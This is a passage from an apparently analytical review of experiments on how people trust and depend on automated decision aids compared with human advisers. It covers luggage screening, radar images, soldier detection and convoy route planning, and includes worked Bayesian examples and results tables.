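*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested this with 127 participants, who did a detection task with and without an aid. The difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid varied between participants. Performance with the aid always fell short of the optimum. It fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which are the conditions in which the aid could help most. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their dependence enough when the aid gets better or the task gets harder, and that they lose substantial accuracy as a result. The soldier table shows the same pattern, since error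 rates of .13 and .27 don't reduce accuracy with the 60% aid but reduce it by more than six percentage points with the 90% aid.

People seem to underuse advice from other people too. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants showed high disuse of both. A general reluctance to take advice may therefore explain much of the disuse in the soldier experiments, without any special belief about automation.

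### High expectations without overuse

The soldier experiments are odd evidence for the claim that high expectations make people depend on a machine too much at first. If students with a d′ of 1.74 had fully acted on a forecast of 93%, they would have erred on about 73% of the slides where the aid was wrong and 1% of those where it was right. They actually erred on 27% and 13%, respectively.

The students in the aid-first experiment and the participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments knew how reliable their aids were, so they had less need to rely on the schema or any other beliefs about machines they brought with them. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how an unprompted forecast affects behaviour. They do show that having a good reason to expect a lot from an aid isn't enough to make people overuse it, since participants who were clearly told that their aid was 93%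 accurate still used it too little.

A high forecast could still raise dependence, but from a low starting point. Suppose people expect 93% accuracy from a machine and 77% from a peer, and shift their criterion half as far as those beliefs warrant. They will then treat the machine as if it were right about 78% of the time and the peer as if they were right about 65% of the time. If the machine's true reliability is 78%, the inflated forecast and the insufficient adjustment cancel out, and people will use the machine about as much as they should. They will overuse it only if it is less than 78% reliable.

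On these assumptions, the label would change people's answers even though they underused every good aid. Comparing groups whose aids had different labels could reveal this effect, provided that nobody told them the aid's reliability, but comparing their performance with the optimum would not.

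## Luggage screening and radar images with expert and novice labels

The human adviser in the soldier experiments was an untrained student, so the experiments could not separate people's beliefs about machines from their judgments of competence. In her 2005 dissertation, Madhavan presented both human and machine advisers as experts or novices, so she could compare a machine with a human who had the same label.

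### Experts and novices of both kinds

In the first of Madhavan's two studies, people judged advisers they had not yet worked with and showed a bias toward automation. She found no sign that the machine's lead in perceived reliability depended on whether the advisers were experts or novices. The machine apparently kept its lead even over a human expert, which partly answers the objection that Dzindolet's students were only being pessimistic about an untrained peer. Trust favoured the machine less consistently.

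In the second study, participants screened luggage with one of the advisers and learned from experience how accurate it was. Madhavan and her supervisor, Douglas Wiegmann, published the work in 2007 under nearly the same title as the dissertation. Spain (2009) reports in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* that each participant screened 200 bags for contraband, and that the adviser was right on either 70% or 90% of them, which means it gave either 60 or 20 wrong verdicts.

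Participants depended more on the novice machine than on the novice human, as a bias toward automation would suggest. But once expert advisers made mistakes, compliance and reliance dropped significantly for the machine compared with the human. Yet when Madhavan asked participants after the task how much they trusted their adviser, they always rated machines higher.

According to Spain, when the machine was 70% reliable, participants at first complied with it more if they thought it was an expert than if they thought it was a novice. The difference faded as they learned how accurate it was, and by the end they complied more with the novice. They also thought the novice was more reliable, although both had the same record. When the machine was 90% reliable, they thought the expert was more reliable.

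Correcting a high expectation would explain why the difference faded, but not why it reversed. The all-or-none belief described earlier could explain the reversal. As an invented example, suppose a person is 90% sure that an expert machine is sound and right 95% of the time, and thinks that otherwise it is faulty and right 55% of the time. The same person expects a novice machine to be right about 70% of the time, and holds this expectation as firmly as if it were based on ten earlier verdicts. The table shows what the person should think of each machine after 20 verdicts.

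| Verdicts seen so far | Estimated accuracy of the "expert" machine | Estimated accuracy of the "novice" machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% |
| 14 right out of 20 | 56% | 70% |
| 18 right out of 20 | 95% | 83% |

The estimates follow the pattern that Spain describes, with the expert machine ahead when the record is good and behind when it is poor. The expert machine's estimate falls below its true accuracy of 70% because the person in the illustration considers only two possibilities, that the machine is sound or that it is faulty. When it errs too often to be sound, the person concludes that it is faulty and assumes that it is hardly better than a coin toss. The estimate for a human expert would not fall in this way if people accept that even good screeners have bad days. The illustration shows only that the pattern would make sense if people held this belief about machines, and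 participants may have reasoned differently.

Spain took the result to mean that people forgive a novice's errors more readily than an expert's. But Madhavan later wrote of the 2007 work that people with "novice" aids were probably more sensitive to easy errors, in which the aid misses something the person can plainly see. Both interpretations could be right if people tolerate a novice's mistakes on hard bags but take an obvious mistake as proof of the incompetence they expected.

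The comparison between the two novices is weak because "novice" means different things for a person and a machine. A novice screener has barely started to learn the job, while a novice machine is a finished product that somebody thought worth installing. Participants might reasonably have assumed that the machine was better, in which case they relied on it more because they thought it was more competent, not because they had any special faith in machines. This explanation fits the results for the experts less well. If participants judged the expert person and the expert machine by their records, they should have relied on both about equally after the same mistakes.

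### Trust and behaviour pointing in different directions

According to the perfect automation schema, people depend less on a machine after an error because they lose trust in it. In Madhavan's second study, compliance and reliance fell for the expert machine as the schema predicts, but trust remained higher for machines than for humans. If a loss of trust caused the drop in dependence, the trust ratings should have reflected it.

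Support for the schema's claim about errors therefore depends on the measure. Mistakes reduced agreement with the expert machine more than agreement with the expert human, but they didn't push trust in machines below trust in humans. Dzindolet and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2002, when students reported favouring automated aids but then turned them down more often. But *Who's the real expert here?* found that trust ratings strongly predicted whose advice people followed in a task with two advisers at once.

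One possible reason for the mismatch is that trust questionnaires cover more than accuracy. Spain's questionnaire, a version of a widely used scale, included questions about whether the aid had integrity and whether it was likely to behave deceptively. People can rate a machine well on both and still think it misses too many knives.

Deference might also explain some of the difference in behaviour. Overruling an experienced screener can feel presumptuous, even after the screener has made several mistakes, but people have no reason to feel awkward about overruling a program or a trainee. They would then keep following the expert human out of something like politeness, which would make the expert machine look harshly treated by comparison. This would fit the high trust ratings for machines, since the difference would come from how people treat senior colleagues. Madhavan's design can't rule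 this out. An experimenter could test it by assuring participants that the human adviser will never see their answers.

Spain's own experiment shows how a trust rating can mislead even when the only adviser is a machine. For each image, his aid displayed a message that a target could be present, with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence. Participants then answered and rated how much they trusted "the system's diagnosis" from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.07 at 75% confidence, 2.57 at 50% and 2.49 at 25%. But the 25% message was as informative as the 75% one, because a target was absent on three quarters of the 25% trials.

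Participants did use the 25% message. They answered "present" on only 36% of those trials, compared with 75% when the aid was 75% confident. Many wrote afterwards that they thought the system was wrong when its confidence was low. The trust question may have confused them. Someone who reads "a target could be present, confidence 25%" and concludes that there is probably no target has followed the aid, but may well say for the same reason that they don't trust its diagnosis.

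### An advanced aid and an obsolete one

Experiments that give different descriptions of the same machine don't need to match a human with a machine. They can't show whether people treat machines differently from humans, but they show how much a machine's pedigree matters. In an earlier experiment that Spain describes, Dijkstra (1999) gave people three law cases, an attorney's notes that were always right and advice from an "expert" computer system that was always wrong. People relied on the computer too much, and Dijkstra attributed this to its advertised expertise. But every participant had the expert version, with no other description for comparison, so they might have relied just as much on a computer without that title.

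In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss had 41 students at Old Dominion University play inspectors looking for enemy targets in simulated radar images. Some read that their decision aid was highly advanced, with sophisticated algorithms and superior test scores, while others read that it was obsolete, with outdated algorithms and inferior scores. Each image appeared for one second, followed by the aid's message and its stated confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. On a quarter of the trials there was no message. After each answer, the students learned whether they were right.

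The stated confidence was accurate, since targets were present on 75%, 50% and 25% of the corresponding trials. Every student saw 192 images, half clear and half badly degraded. Spain and Bliss measured "compliance" as the number of times a student answered "present", because the aid never reported that a target was absent.

The description of the aid mattered on the poor images but made no detectable difference on the clear ones. On the clear images, students answered "present" on an average of 18.39 out of 24 trials when the aid was 75% confident, 12.51 when it was 50% confident and 8.20 when it was 25% confident.

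| Aid's stated confidence | Targets in 24 poor images | "Present" answers, advanced aid | "Present" answers, obsolete aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 20.34 | 17.82 |
| 50% | 12 | 15.74 | 12.81 |
| 25% | 6 | 8.95 | 10.09 |

The difference at 50% was statistically significant, the difference at 75% was borderline (p = .05), and the difference at 25% was well within chance. Students who thought the aid was advanced followed its confidence more closely. Their "present" answers rose by 11.4 between the lowest and highest confidence, compared with 7.7 for the others. It makes sense to give a message more weight if one thinks its source is competent.

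The difference at 50% is harder to justify, because a 50% message gives no information about the target, no matter how good the system is. Students may have reacted mainly to the words "a target could be present" and treated them as an alarm that sounded more serious coming from an advanced system.

The label mattered only on unclear images, which suggests that people shift their criterion rather than give in on a fixed share of disagreements, a simpler account that Bartlett and McCarley could not rule out. However, the experiment was small, with 41 students split into two groups.

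### Guessing with a better label

The students did little more than guess on the poor images. When the aid was 50% confident, those with the advanced aid raised a false alarm on 68% of the images without a target. That rate and their average of 15.74 "present" answers imply that they found about 63% of the targets. With the obsolete aid, the false-alarm rate was 58% and the implied hit rate was about 49%. Both groups said "present" at least as often when there was no target as when there was one. Spain reports the same problem in his dissertation, where average d′ on the poor images was between −0.18 and 0.07 in every condition.

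When people can't see the target and the aid is only 50% confident, "present" and "absent" are equally likely to be right, so the label changed the students' guesses without making them less accurate. At 75% confidence, someone who can see nothing does best by answering "present" every time, which would be right on 18 of 24 trials. Based on the published hit and false-alarm figures, the group with the advanced aid got about 15.9 right and the group with the obsolete aid about 14.9, even though the advanced-aid group had a higher false-alarm rate (87% against 74%).

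Spain and Bliss saw the extra false alarms as a drawback and compared them to automation bias. But in this task a false alarm was no worse than a miss, so the extra false alarms have to be weighed against the extra hits. The evidence for the extra false alarms is also weaker than it looks. The difference at 75% confidence was not statistically significant. The paper gives p = .01 for the difference at 50%, but the averages and standard deviations reported with it imply a value of about .13.

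Spain's dissertation has a similar problem. He considered compliance ideal when people answered "present" at a rate equal to the aid's stated confidence, so on 75% of trials when the stated confidence was 75%. By this standard, participants with the expert aid complied too much on poor images, answering "present" on 82% of those trials. But someone who can see nothing in the images and answers "present" on 75% of trials will be right only 62.5% of the time. Answering "present" on 82% of trials raises this to 66%, and always answering "present" raises it to 75%, so these participants were complying too little.

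### What the dissertation adds

The dissertation used the same radar task as the experiment with Bliss, in the same laboratory, so it isn't a fully independent replication. But it had twice as many people with an aid and many more measures of trust. Of 115 students, Spain dropped nine who had given the same answer on every trial. Of the remaining 106, 80 had an aid and 26 worked alone.

Spain also printed his labels in full. He wrote them in the style of earlier studies, including Madhavan and Wiegmann's, so they give some idea of what "expert" and "novice" can mean for a machine.

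| What participants read about | "Novice" aid | "Expert" aid |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Contrast Detector | Super Contrast Detector |
| Developer | A small technical college in the Midwest | The nation's top military research firm |
| Database of weapons and targets | Limited | Extensive |
| Algorithms | "Relatively ineffective" | "Highly effective" |
| Recent tests | Below the military standard | Set the military standard |
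| Use | The Defense Department was considering limited field tests | The military was using it in the Middle East |

Twenty people checked beforehand that the two descriptions were comparable in language and length, and Spain rewrote one part that they rated poorly. Participants then had to pass a short quiz about their aid before starting. Few experiments on labels take as much care to make sure that people have read and understood them.

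These descriptions give much more than a rank of expert or novice. Participants with the novice aid read that its algorithms didn't work well and that it had fallen short in tests. If they trusted it less, they had believed what they read, and we don't need a general belief about machines to explain that. The same is true of the expert aid. Spain's labels are good for testing whether a stated reputation affects answers, but they are very different from the bare word "automation" that is supposed to trigger the perfect automation schema.

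Before the first trial, participants gave the expert aid an average trust rating of 4.82 on a seven-point scale and the novice aid 3.64. Even the expert aid's rating was only moderately above the midpoint of 4, so participants don't seem to have believed it was near-perfect. However, the ratings didn't measure how many errors participants expected, and the instructions had warned that the aid might not always be correct.

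The label also had a modest effect on behaviour. On trials with a message, participants answered "present" 58% of the time with the expert aid and 52% with the novice aid. Their false-alarm rates were 51% and 45%, respectively. The average criterion c was −0.17 with the expert aid and −0.03 with the novice aid, so the expert label made people readier to say "present". Spain found no effect of the label on overall scores, so the label seems to have shifted the criterion without changing sensitivity.

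The aid did nothing for sensitivity either. Average d′ was 0.29 for the participants with an aid and 0.31 for those without one.

### How long a label lasts

Spain expected trust in the expert aid to fall faster than trust in the novice aid, as the perfect automation schema predicts. He measured trust after every message. Trust and compliance both declined during the experiment, but no faster for the expert aid than for the novice aid. Participants trusted the expert aid more and complied with it more throughout.

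The questionnaires gave slightly different results, with trust averaging 3.31 for the expert aid and 2.84 for the novice aid at the end of the sessions. If the questionnaires before and after use are comparable, trust fell by about 1.5 points for the expert and 0.8 for the novice, narrowing the gap from 1.2 points to about 0.5. The larger drop for the expert could be a harsher reaction to its errors, but correcting a better first impression would produce the same pattern, and trust in the expert did not fall below trust in the novice.

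Participants in Madhavan and Wiegmann's study complied less with the expert machine than with the novice. Spain suggested that they judged the expert machine more severely than his own participants did because their aid gave only a plain verdict, whereas his showed how confident it was. This seems right. A screener can recognise at once that an aid was wrong to report a knife in a harmless bag, but an aid that is 50% confident of a target hasn't clearly made a mistake whether or not the target is there. Participants with Spain's expert aid may therefore never have seen it make the kind of error that is supposed to end a belief in perfect machines.

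In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, a technical report for the tractor maker Deere & Company, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) varied how they described an automated system that helped people run a simulated warehouse. Small differences in the description changed how well people expected the system to perform, and people who expected more depended on it more. The effect survived some of the system's failures, then disappeared as people gained experience. Older adults showed much the same pattern as younger ones, although they complied with the system and relied on it more overall.

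A favourable description of a machine wore off in the warehouse, lasted in the radar task and backfired in luggage screening. The quality of the evidence about the machine probably explains some of this. Warehouse workers and luggage screeners could judge their aid by its mistakes, and many did. In the radar task, the aid gave probabilities and half the images were almost unreadable, so participants had little reason to abandon what they had read at the start. When Spain asked them how reliable the aid was, their answers averaged about 57% for the aid labelled expert and 50% for the one labelled novice, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

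Only the luggage result shows the reversal needed to support the schema, and it appeared when the machine was wrong on three bags in ten. People may have good reason to be disappointed by an aid that inaccurate. A stricter test would give people a machine that is clearly better than they are and check whether an "expert" label still backfires.

### A machine without a pedigree

In all these experiments, participants read something about how good the machine was supposed to be. In Madhavan's 2014 study of emergent technologies, half of the forty students were told only that they would have an automated aid. The other half read how the system had been developed, what it did, that it was new, and that its credibility was not yet established. Every student screened 200 bags with the aid at 70% reliability and 200 with it at 90%, and the order varied between students.

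Students who knew only that the aid was automated trusted it less than students who had read that the system was unproven, with average ratings of 5.59 and 6.90. If people assume that machines are nearly perfect, the students who knew only that it was automated should have trusted it most, since nothing they read gave them a reason to doubt it. Madhavan pointed out that the result goes against Dijkstra's view that people credit automation with great expertise, particularly when they know little about it.

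She measured trust only after each block of 200 bags, so the students may still have started with high expectations. The result could fit the schema if those who knew least about the aid had the highest hopes and were the most disappointed. Asking the students for a forecast before the first bag would have shown what they expected.

The students who had read the description also relied on the aid more when it was 70% reliable, agreeing with 74% of its "no knife" verdicts, compared with 63% for the others. At 90% reliability, there was no significant difference. Averaged over both blocks, the students who had read the description agreed with 62% of the "knife" verdicts, compared with 55% for the others. Madhavan treated this difference as significant too, but she reported p = .07, which is above her threshold of .05, and her test statistic corresponds to a value nearer .085. The evidence that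 the description affected compliance is therefore weak.

Madhavan concluded that the description led to more appropriate use of the aid, and her figures support this for the "no knife" verdicts. Only one bag in five held a knife, so if the 70% aid was equally accurate on bags with and without one, about 90% of its "no knife" verdicts were right but only 37% of its "knife" verdicts. A screener who never made a mistake would agree with those shares of the verdicts, while one who could see nothing should accept every "no knife" verdict and reject every "knife" verdict. Agreeing with 74% of the "no knife" verdicts is therefore too little, but better than agreeing with 63%.

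The students had the opposite problem with the "knife" verdicts, which they agreed with too often. At 70% reliability, they agreed with 57% of these verdicts on average, though only about 37% were right. If the description did raise compliance, it may have led the students to stop more harmless bags. Airports might accept the extra searches because missing a knife is worse than searching a harmless bag, but the added compliance would count as appropriate use only if the students had been told this.

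We also can't tell from the experiment which part of the description mattered. The students who read it learned both what the system did and that it was unproven. Madhavan thought that knowing how the system worked gave them a greater sense of control, and that this outweighed doubts about its credibility. That is plausible, but checking it would take a third group that read that the system was proven, which the experiment didn't have. With such a group, she could have measured the effect of a good reputation separately from the effect of having any description.

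Taken with the radar experiments, this suggests that people infer less from the word "automated" alone than the perfect automation schema implies. They use the expert or novice label to judge how well the machine should perform, and so how surprised to be when it fails. In Madhavan's luggage study, dependence dropped sharply for the machine that participants believed to be an expert, while the novice machine kept its advantage over the novice human. If people reacted strongly to errors simply because a machine made them, dependence on the novice machine should have dropped too.

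## What a visible mistake does to trust in a machine and in a person

Madhavan's participants followed an expert machine less after it made mistakes, and the drop was larger than for an expert human. The Cameron group had already studied mistakes, but only those of machines. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students searched the Fort Sill slides for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but they distrusted it after seeing it make errors, even when it was reliable. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when the extra trust was unwarranted.

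The perfect automation schema predicts both the high initial trust and the later distrust. It also predicts that a mistake reduces trust in a machine more than trust in a human, but these studies had no human aid for comparison. The students might have lost just as much trust in the previous participant. To find out, the group would have had to show other students the same errors and attribute them to a person.

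### Why an explanation helps

The benefit of an explanation makes sense if people think a machine is either sound or faulty. In the earlier example, a sound machine erred on 1% of trials and a faulty one on 40%, so a single mistake cut the person's estimate of the machine's accuracy from about 95% to 67%.

Now suppose someone explains that, even when the machine is sound, shadows shaped like people make it err on 10% of slides. The person then starts with a lower estimate of the machine's accuracy, about 87%. But a mistake is now much weaker evidence of a fault. It lowers the probability that the machine is sound from 90% to 69%, and the estimate of its accuracy from 87% to 81%. After a mistake, this person therefore trusts the machine more than someone who hadn't heard about the shadows.

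By the same reasoning, an explanation can lead to unwarranted trust. Suppose the machine is faulty and right on only 60% of slides. It still has about a 38% chance of getting at least seven of the first ten right. If it gets exactly seven right, a person who expects a sound machine to err on 1% of slides will be almost certain it is faulty, but the person who heard about the shadows will still be 71% sure it is sound and will estimate its accuracy at about 81%.

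An explanation also has a practical use, because a student who knows about the shadows can check for one before accepting a verdict. People seem to mind errors less when they can allow for them. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, describes experiments by Muir and Moray in which people ran a simulated industrial process. Small, variable errors damaged trust as much as large, constant ones, because people learned to compensate for the constant ones.

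People don't always trust a machine less after it fails. Ross also mentions a 1998 study by Gempler and Wickens, in which people relied heavily on an automated traffic display even though several failures badly hurt their performance. Their reported trust in the display didn't change.

### Mistakes that people can see for themselves

A mistake can't lower trust unless the person notices it, and people sometimes notice an aid's mistakes more easily than their own. Ross explains how this can happen in the soldier task when students answer before seeing the aid's answer. A student who has seen a soldier knows the aid is wrong if it reports "absent", but a student who has seen nothing can't tell whether a report of "present" is correct or a false alarm.

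Suppose 100 slides contain a soldier, and the student and the aid each independently find 80 of them. The aid will miss 16 of the soldiers that the student finds, and the student will know about all 16. The student will miss 20 soldiers and, without feedback, won't know for certain about any of them. The aid will therefore look worse to the student, although they are equally good. The same would happen with a human adviser, so people can distrust a reliable aid without having any special belief about machines.

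False alarms are easier to explain away. In a flight simulation by Mosier and Skitka, which Ross also describes, an automated warning falsely indicated an engine fire. 74% of the crews later remembered signs of fire that had not been there.

People are most likely to notice an aid's mistake when the task is easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson studied mistakes on easy and difficult trials in two target detection experiments published in 2006. In the first, the automated aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. In the second, it erred either only on difficult trials or on both kinds, and the researchers also varied whether its errors were misses or false alarms.

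In both experiments, participants whose aid made easy errors trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also became more willing to say that a target was present, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

An aid that errs only on easy trials is right on all the difficult ones. Suppose there are 100 easy and 100 difficult trials, and the person needs no help with the easy ones. Two aids each make 30 errors, so both are 85% reliable. If the errors are all on difficult trials, a person who ignores the aid on easy trials and copies it on difficult ones will get 170 right. If they are all on easy trials, the same strategy will get all 200 right. Easy errors do the least harm, since the person can correct them, but in the first experiment they made participants reject the aid's advice on difficult trials, where participants most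 needed it.

### What an easy miss says about competence

It would be sensible to take a human adviser's mistake on an easy case seriously. A screener who overlooks a large knife in a nearly empty bag will probably also overlook a penknife behind an umbrella. Suppose a competent screener misses 0.5% of knives in easy bags and 30% in hard ones, while an incompetent screener misses 10% and 50%. One easy miss then multiplies the odds that the screener is incompetent by 20, and one hard miss multiplies them by only about 1.7, so it would take about six hard misses to raise the odds as much as one easy miss. Two screeners with the same overall record could therefore deserve very different levels of trust.

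Inferring general incompetence from easy errors is less safe for a machine than for a person, because what is easy for a person may be hard for a program. Ross writes that Dzindolet and colleagues made this point in 2003, when they warned against judging an aid's competence by how difficult people find the items it gets wrong. If participants in the 2006 experiments took easy errors as a sign of general incompetence, they were judging the machine as they would judge a person, rather than holding it to a special standard of perfection.

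But people whose aid erred on easy trials may simply have noticed more errors. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to automation errors, attributes the effect of such errors to how much they stand out. A person whose aid errs only on hard trials may miss many of its mistakes and reasonably conclude that it is more reliable.

One way to separate these explanations is to show people every error. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did roughly this with 577 US adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants saw the result of each of an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, and then a summary. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

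Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .16). So when everyone could see all the errors, it made little difference whether they were easy, which suggests that visibility explains at least part of the 2006 result.

It may not be the whole explanation. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants did respond differently to easy and hard errors (p = .036). Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate when it made errors on easy tasks. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

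The bids also give some idea of whether people overreact to mistakes. If the tool kept failing at the rate participants had seen, using it would be worth an average of 45 cents after one error in ten, 35 after three and 25 after five. Between one error and five, its value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. Participants bid too little after one error, perhaps because they disliked risk or doubted their own ability to write the prompts, but they didn't react too strongly to further errors. Nobody saw the tool succeed ten times out of ten, so the first mistake may have caused most of the loss of trust. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes such a "first failure effect", in which the first failure has a lasting influence on how people treat a system.

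### Human and robot teammates

Unlike these experiments, Ross's final one gave some participants human advisers and others machine advisers, so she could compare how people responded to obvious errors by each. In a simulated search of an office building, her 329 participants watched two video feeds, with 60 clips on each, for terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs. Everyone except a control group had two advisers, one for each feed, that recommended an answer for every clip.

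Some participants heard that their teammates were students who had already completed the study, and saw pictures of two faces, each a composite of many real ones. Others saw two robots, of the same type or different types, and heard that the robots used mathematical algorithms. Teammates were right 75% or 95% of the time. Participants weren't given these figures, and they could ignore the advice.

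Ross expected people to forgive human mistakes more readily than robots' mistakes. To test this, she made a teammate's next recommendation after each error correct and measured how often participants agreed with it. After obvious and moderately obvious errors, participants agreed less often with the human than with the robots. After errors on the hardest clips, they agreed with humans and robots about equally often.

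The effect was weak. The type of teammate accounted for about 5% of the variation in agreement, compared with 52% for how obvious the error was. Across all errors, the difference between humans and robots of the same type was significant (p = .002), but the difference between humans and robots of different types was just short of significant (p = .055). Ross could analyse only the teammates that were right 75% of the time, because a programming mistake had kept those that were right 95% of the time from making errors on the hardest clips.

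Ross suggested that people see an obvious human error as carelessness and a robot's as a harmless glitch. In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, Candrian and Scherer (2023) review contrary evidence that people expect a machine's errors to recur because they think it can't learn, whereas they see human errors as more temporary. In their three studies, people reacted better to an error when the system was described as AI rather than algorithmic. Ross's participants had heard that the robots used mathematical algorithms, so by this account they should have judged the robots harshly.

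She measured agreement after an error but not how much the error had changed it, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. If participants expected more of robots from the start, as the Cameron students expected more of the contrast detector than of a peer, they might have agreed with robots more both before and after an error. The result would then show a bias toward automation that persisted after the error, and participants wouldn't necessarily have punished the humans more. This doesn't easily explain why there was no difference after hard errors, although agreement was highest there, which left less room for a gap.

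Either way, the result goes against the schema. The human teammates were ordinary students, so participants had good reason to expect more of the robots and to be more disappointed by them. Yet obvious errors didn't lower agreement with the robots below agreement with the humans. Overall trust was also about the same, averaging 6.27 out of 9 for humans and 6.43 and 6.21 for the two robot conditions.

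One of Ross's results fits the schema better. Participants gave a robot that was right 95% of the time an average trust rating of 6.64 when it worked alongside a different type of robot that was right 75% of the time, compared with 7.34 when both robots were right 95% of the time. Participants may have taken one robot's mistakes as evidence about robots in general. Reliable humans were rated slightly higher next to an unreliable teammate, though not significantly so. But the drop was smaller and not significant for robots of the same type, whose errors should have counted most against each other. Agreement with the reliable teammate also fell at least as much for humans as for robots, so participants' behaviour again didn't match their ratings.

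### How much ordinary learning can explain

A machine can lose more trust than a human even if people treat their mistakes in exactly the same way. Suppose a person expects a machine to be right 93% of the time and a human 77%, as the Cameron students did, and then sees each give 100 verdicts, of which 70 are right. Let b be the person's initial belief about an adviser's accuracy, and let n be the number of earlier trials that this belief is worth. The new estimate is

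(n × b + 70) / (n + 100).

If both beliefs carry as much weight as 20 trials, the estimate of the machine's accuracy falls by 19 points and the estimate of the human's by about 6. The machine's estimate falls more only because it started further above the true accuracy, and it still ends slightly higher than the human's. Some loss of trust is also sensible with a record this poor. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid may do more harm than good if its reliability is below about 70–75%.

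| What the person assumes | Final estimate for the machine | Final estimate for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Both beliefs are worth 20 trials | 74% | 71% |
| The belief about the machine is worth 10 trials, the belief about the human 100 | 72% | 73.5% |
| Both beliefs are worth 20 trials, and every mistake counts twice | 59% | 57% |
| Both beliefs are worth 20 trials, and only the machine's mistakes count twice | 59% | 71% |

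If both beliefs carry equal weight and all mistakes count equally, the machine always stays ahead. In the second row, the belief about the human is much firmer, which is plausible because everyone has known many people with ordinary eyesight but hardly anyone has used a contrast detector. If the belief about the human carries the weight of 100 trials, the machine falls behind whenever the belief about it carries the weight of fewer than about 18.

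However, firmness alone can produce only a small reversal. Both estimates start above 70% and can't fall below it, so the machine can't end up more than seven points behind. A larger gap would require a different kind of belief, such as the all-or-none view of machines, or a tendency to count a machine's mistakes more heavily than a person's.

In a simulated control task, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures changed trust more than its correct recommendations did. We should expect this from ordinary learning. If a person thinks an aid is right 93% of the time, and gives that belief as much weight as 20 trials of experience, one correct verdict raises the estimate by a third of a percentage point and one mistake lowers it by more than four points.

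If people give too much weight to both advisers' mistakes, the machine still doesn't fall behind. In the third row, both estimates end well below the true 70%, but their order stays the same. Such low estimates could explain why people distrust reliable aids, as the Cameron students did. The schema's claim about errors requires the asymmetry in the last row, where only the machine's mistakes count twice.

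A much smaller asymmetry would be hard to detect, because counting the machine's mistakes just 15% more heavily than the human's would make the two final estimates equal. Equal trust at the end of an experiment could therefore mean that people judged the machine's mistakes slightly more harshly, or that they expected the same of both advisers from the start. Equal expectations would also explain why some experiments since 2022 have found that people forgive AI and humans about equally. Researchers need to measure expectations before the first trial to tell these possibilities apart.

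A more accurate aid would also help. If both advisers are right on 90 of the 100 trials, the weakly held belief about the machine ends at about 90% and the firmly held belief about the human ends at 83.5%. If people still trusted the machine less than the human after that record, the firmness of their first impressions couldn't explain it.

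## Route planning with a human and a machine adviser in conflict

In most of the experiments so far, people had a single adviser for each decision, so researchers compared groups to see whether a human or a machine had more influence. Researchers can also give one person conflicting advice from a human and a machine and see which one the person follows.

*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016) begins with a real case of conflicting human and machine advice, the 2002 mid-air collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. Automated systems on board told one pilot to descend, which he did, and told the other to climb. The second pilot instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The controller apparently did not know where the other plane was heading.

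### The convoy task

Most experiments on such conflicts use Convoy Leader, a computer task from the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which participants choose a route for a military convoy through hostile territory. In *Trust and decision-making*, Lyons, Stokes and colleagues (2009) planned the first studies. Participants would have a map of enemy zones and past roadside bombs, figures such as the fuel each route required, and information from a "local expert". The expert would communicate by emotional video, unemotional video, voice alone or text chat, because the group wanted to know how people come to trust someone they work with at a distance.

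Pearson and colleagues used a version with three routes through a city. A map showed past bombs and enemy territory, and the route with the fewest bombs and the least enemy territory beside it counted as the map's recommendation. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route, based on information he had obtained separately. Neither adviser recommended the third route.

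Route planning differs greatly from luggage screening because neither adviser gives a "present" or "absent" judgement. There are therefore no hits or false alarms, and no compliance or reliance in the strict sense. Researchers can only record which adviser's route a person takes. Several of the convoy papers call this "reliance", but it is dependence in the general sense. A convoy leader who takes the officer's route also rejects the map's, whereas a luggage screener can follow an adviser on some bags and not on others.

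A short calculation shows what this does to small differences in trust. Let h be the probability that the human picks the safest of the three routes, and m the probability that the machine does. Assume that they make their mistakes independently, that a mistaken adviser is equally likely to pick either of the other two routes, and that the person knows nothing else. Once the advisers disagree, the odds that each route is the safest are

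human's route : machine's route : third route = 2h/(1 − h) : 2m/(1 − m) : 1

In the soldier task, the Cameron students expected the human to be right 77% of the time and the machine 93%. Under those expectations, the machine's route has a 77.5% chance of being the safest, the human's 19.5% and the third route 3%. The third route is the best choice only if both advisers do worse than chance.

If a person thinks the machine is right 81% of the time and the human 80%, and has nothing else to go on, they should take the machine's route every time. In the luggage example, with a single adviser and a screener with a d′ of 1.5, the same one-point difference would hardly matter. The ideal screener would go along with a wrong "knife" verdict 59% of the time if the adviser were 81% accurate, and 57% of the time if it were 80% accurate. A conflict can therefore turn a slight preference into one-sided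 choices, so a large majority for one adviser doesn't show that people distrust the other.

### Risk and the shift toward the map

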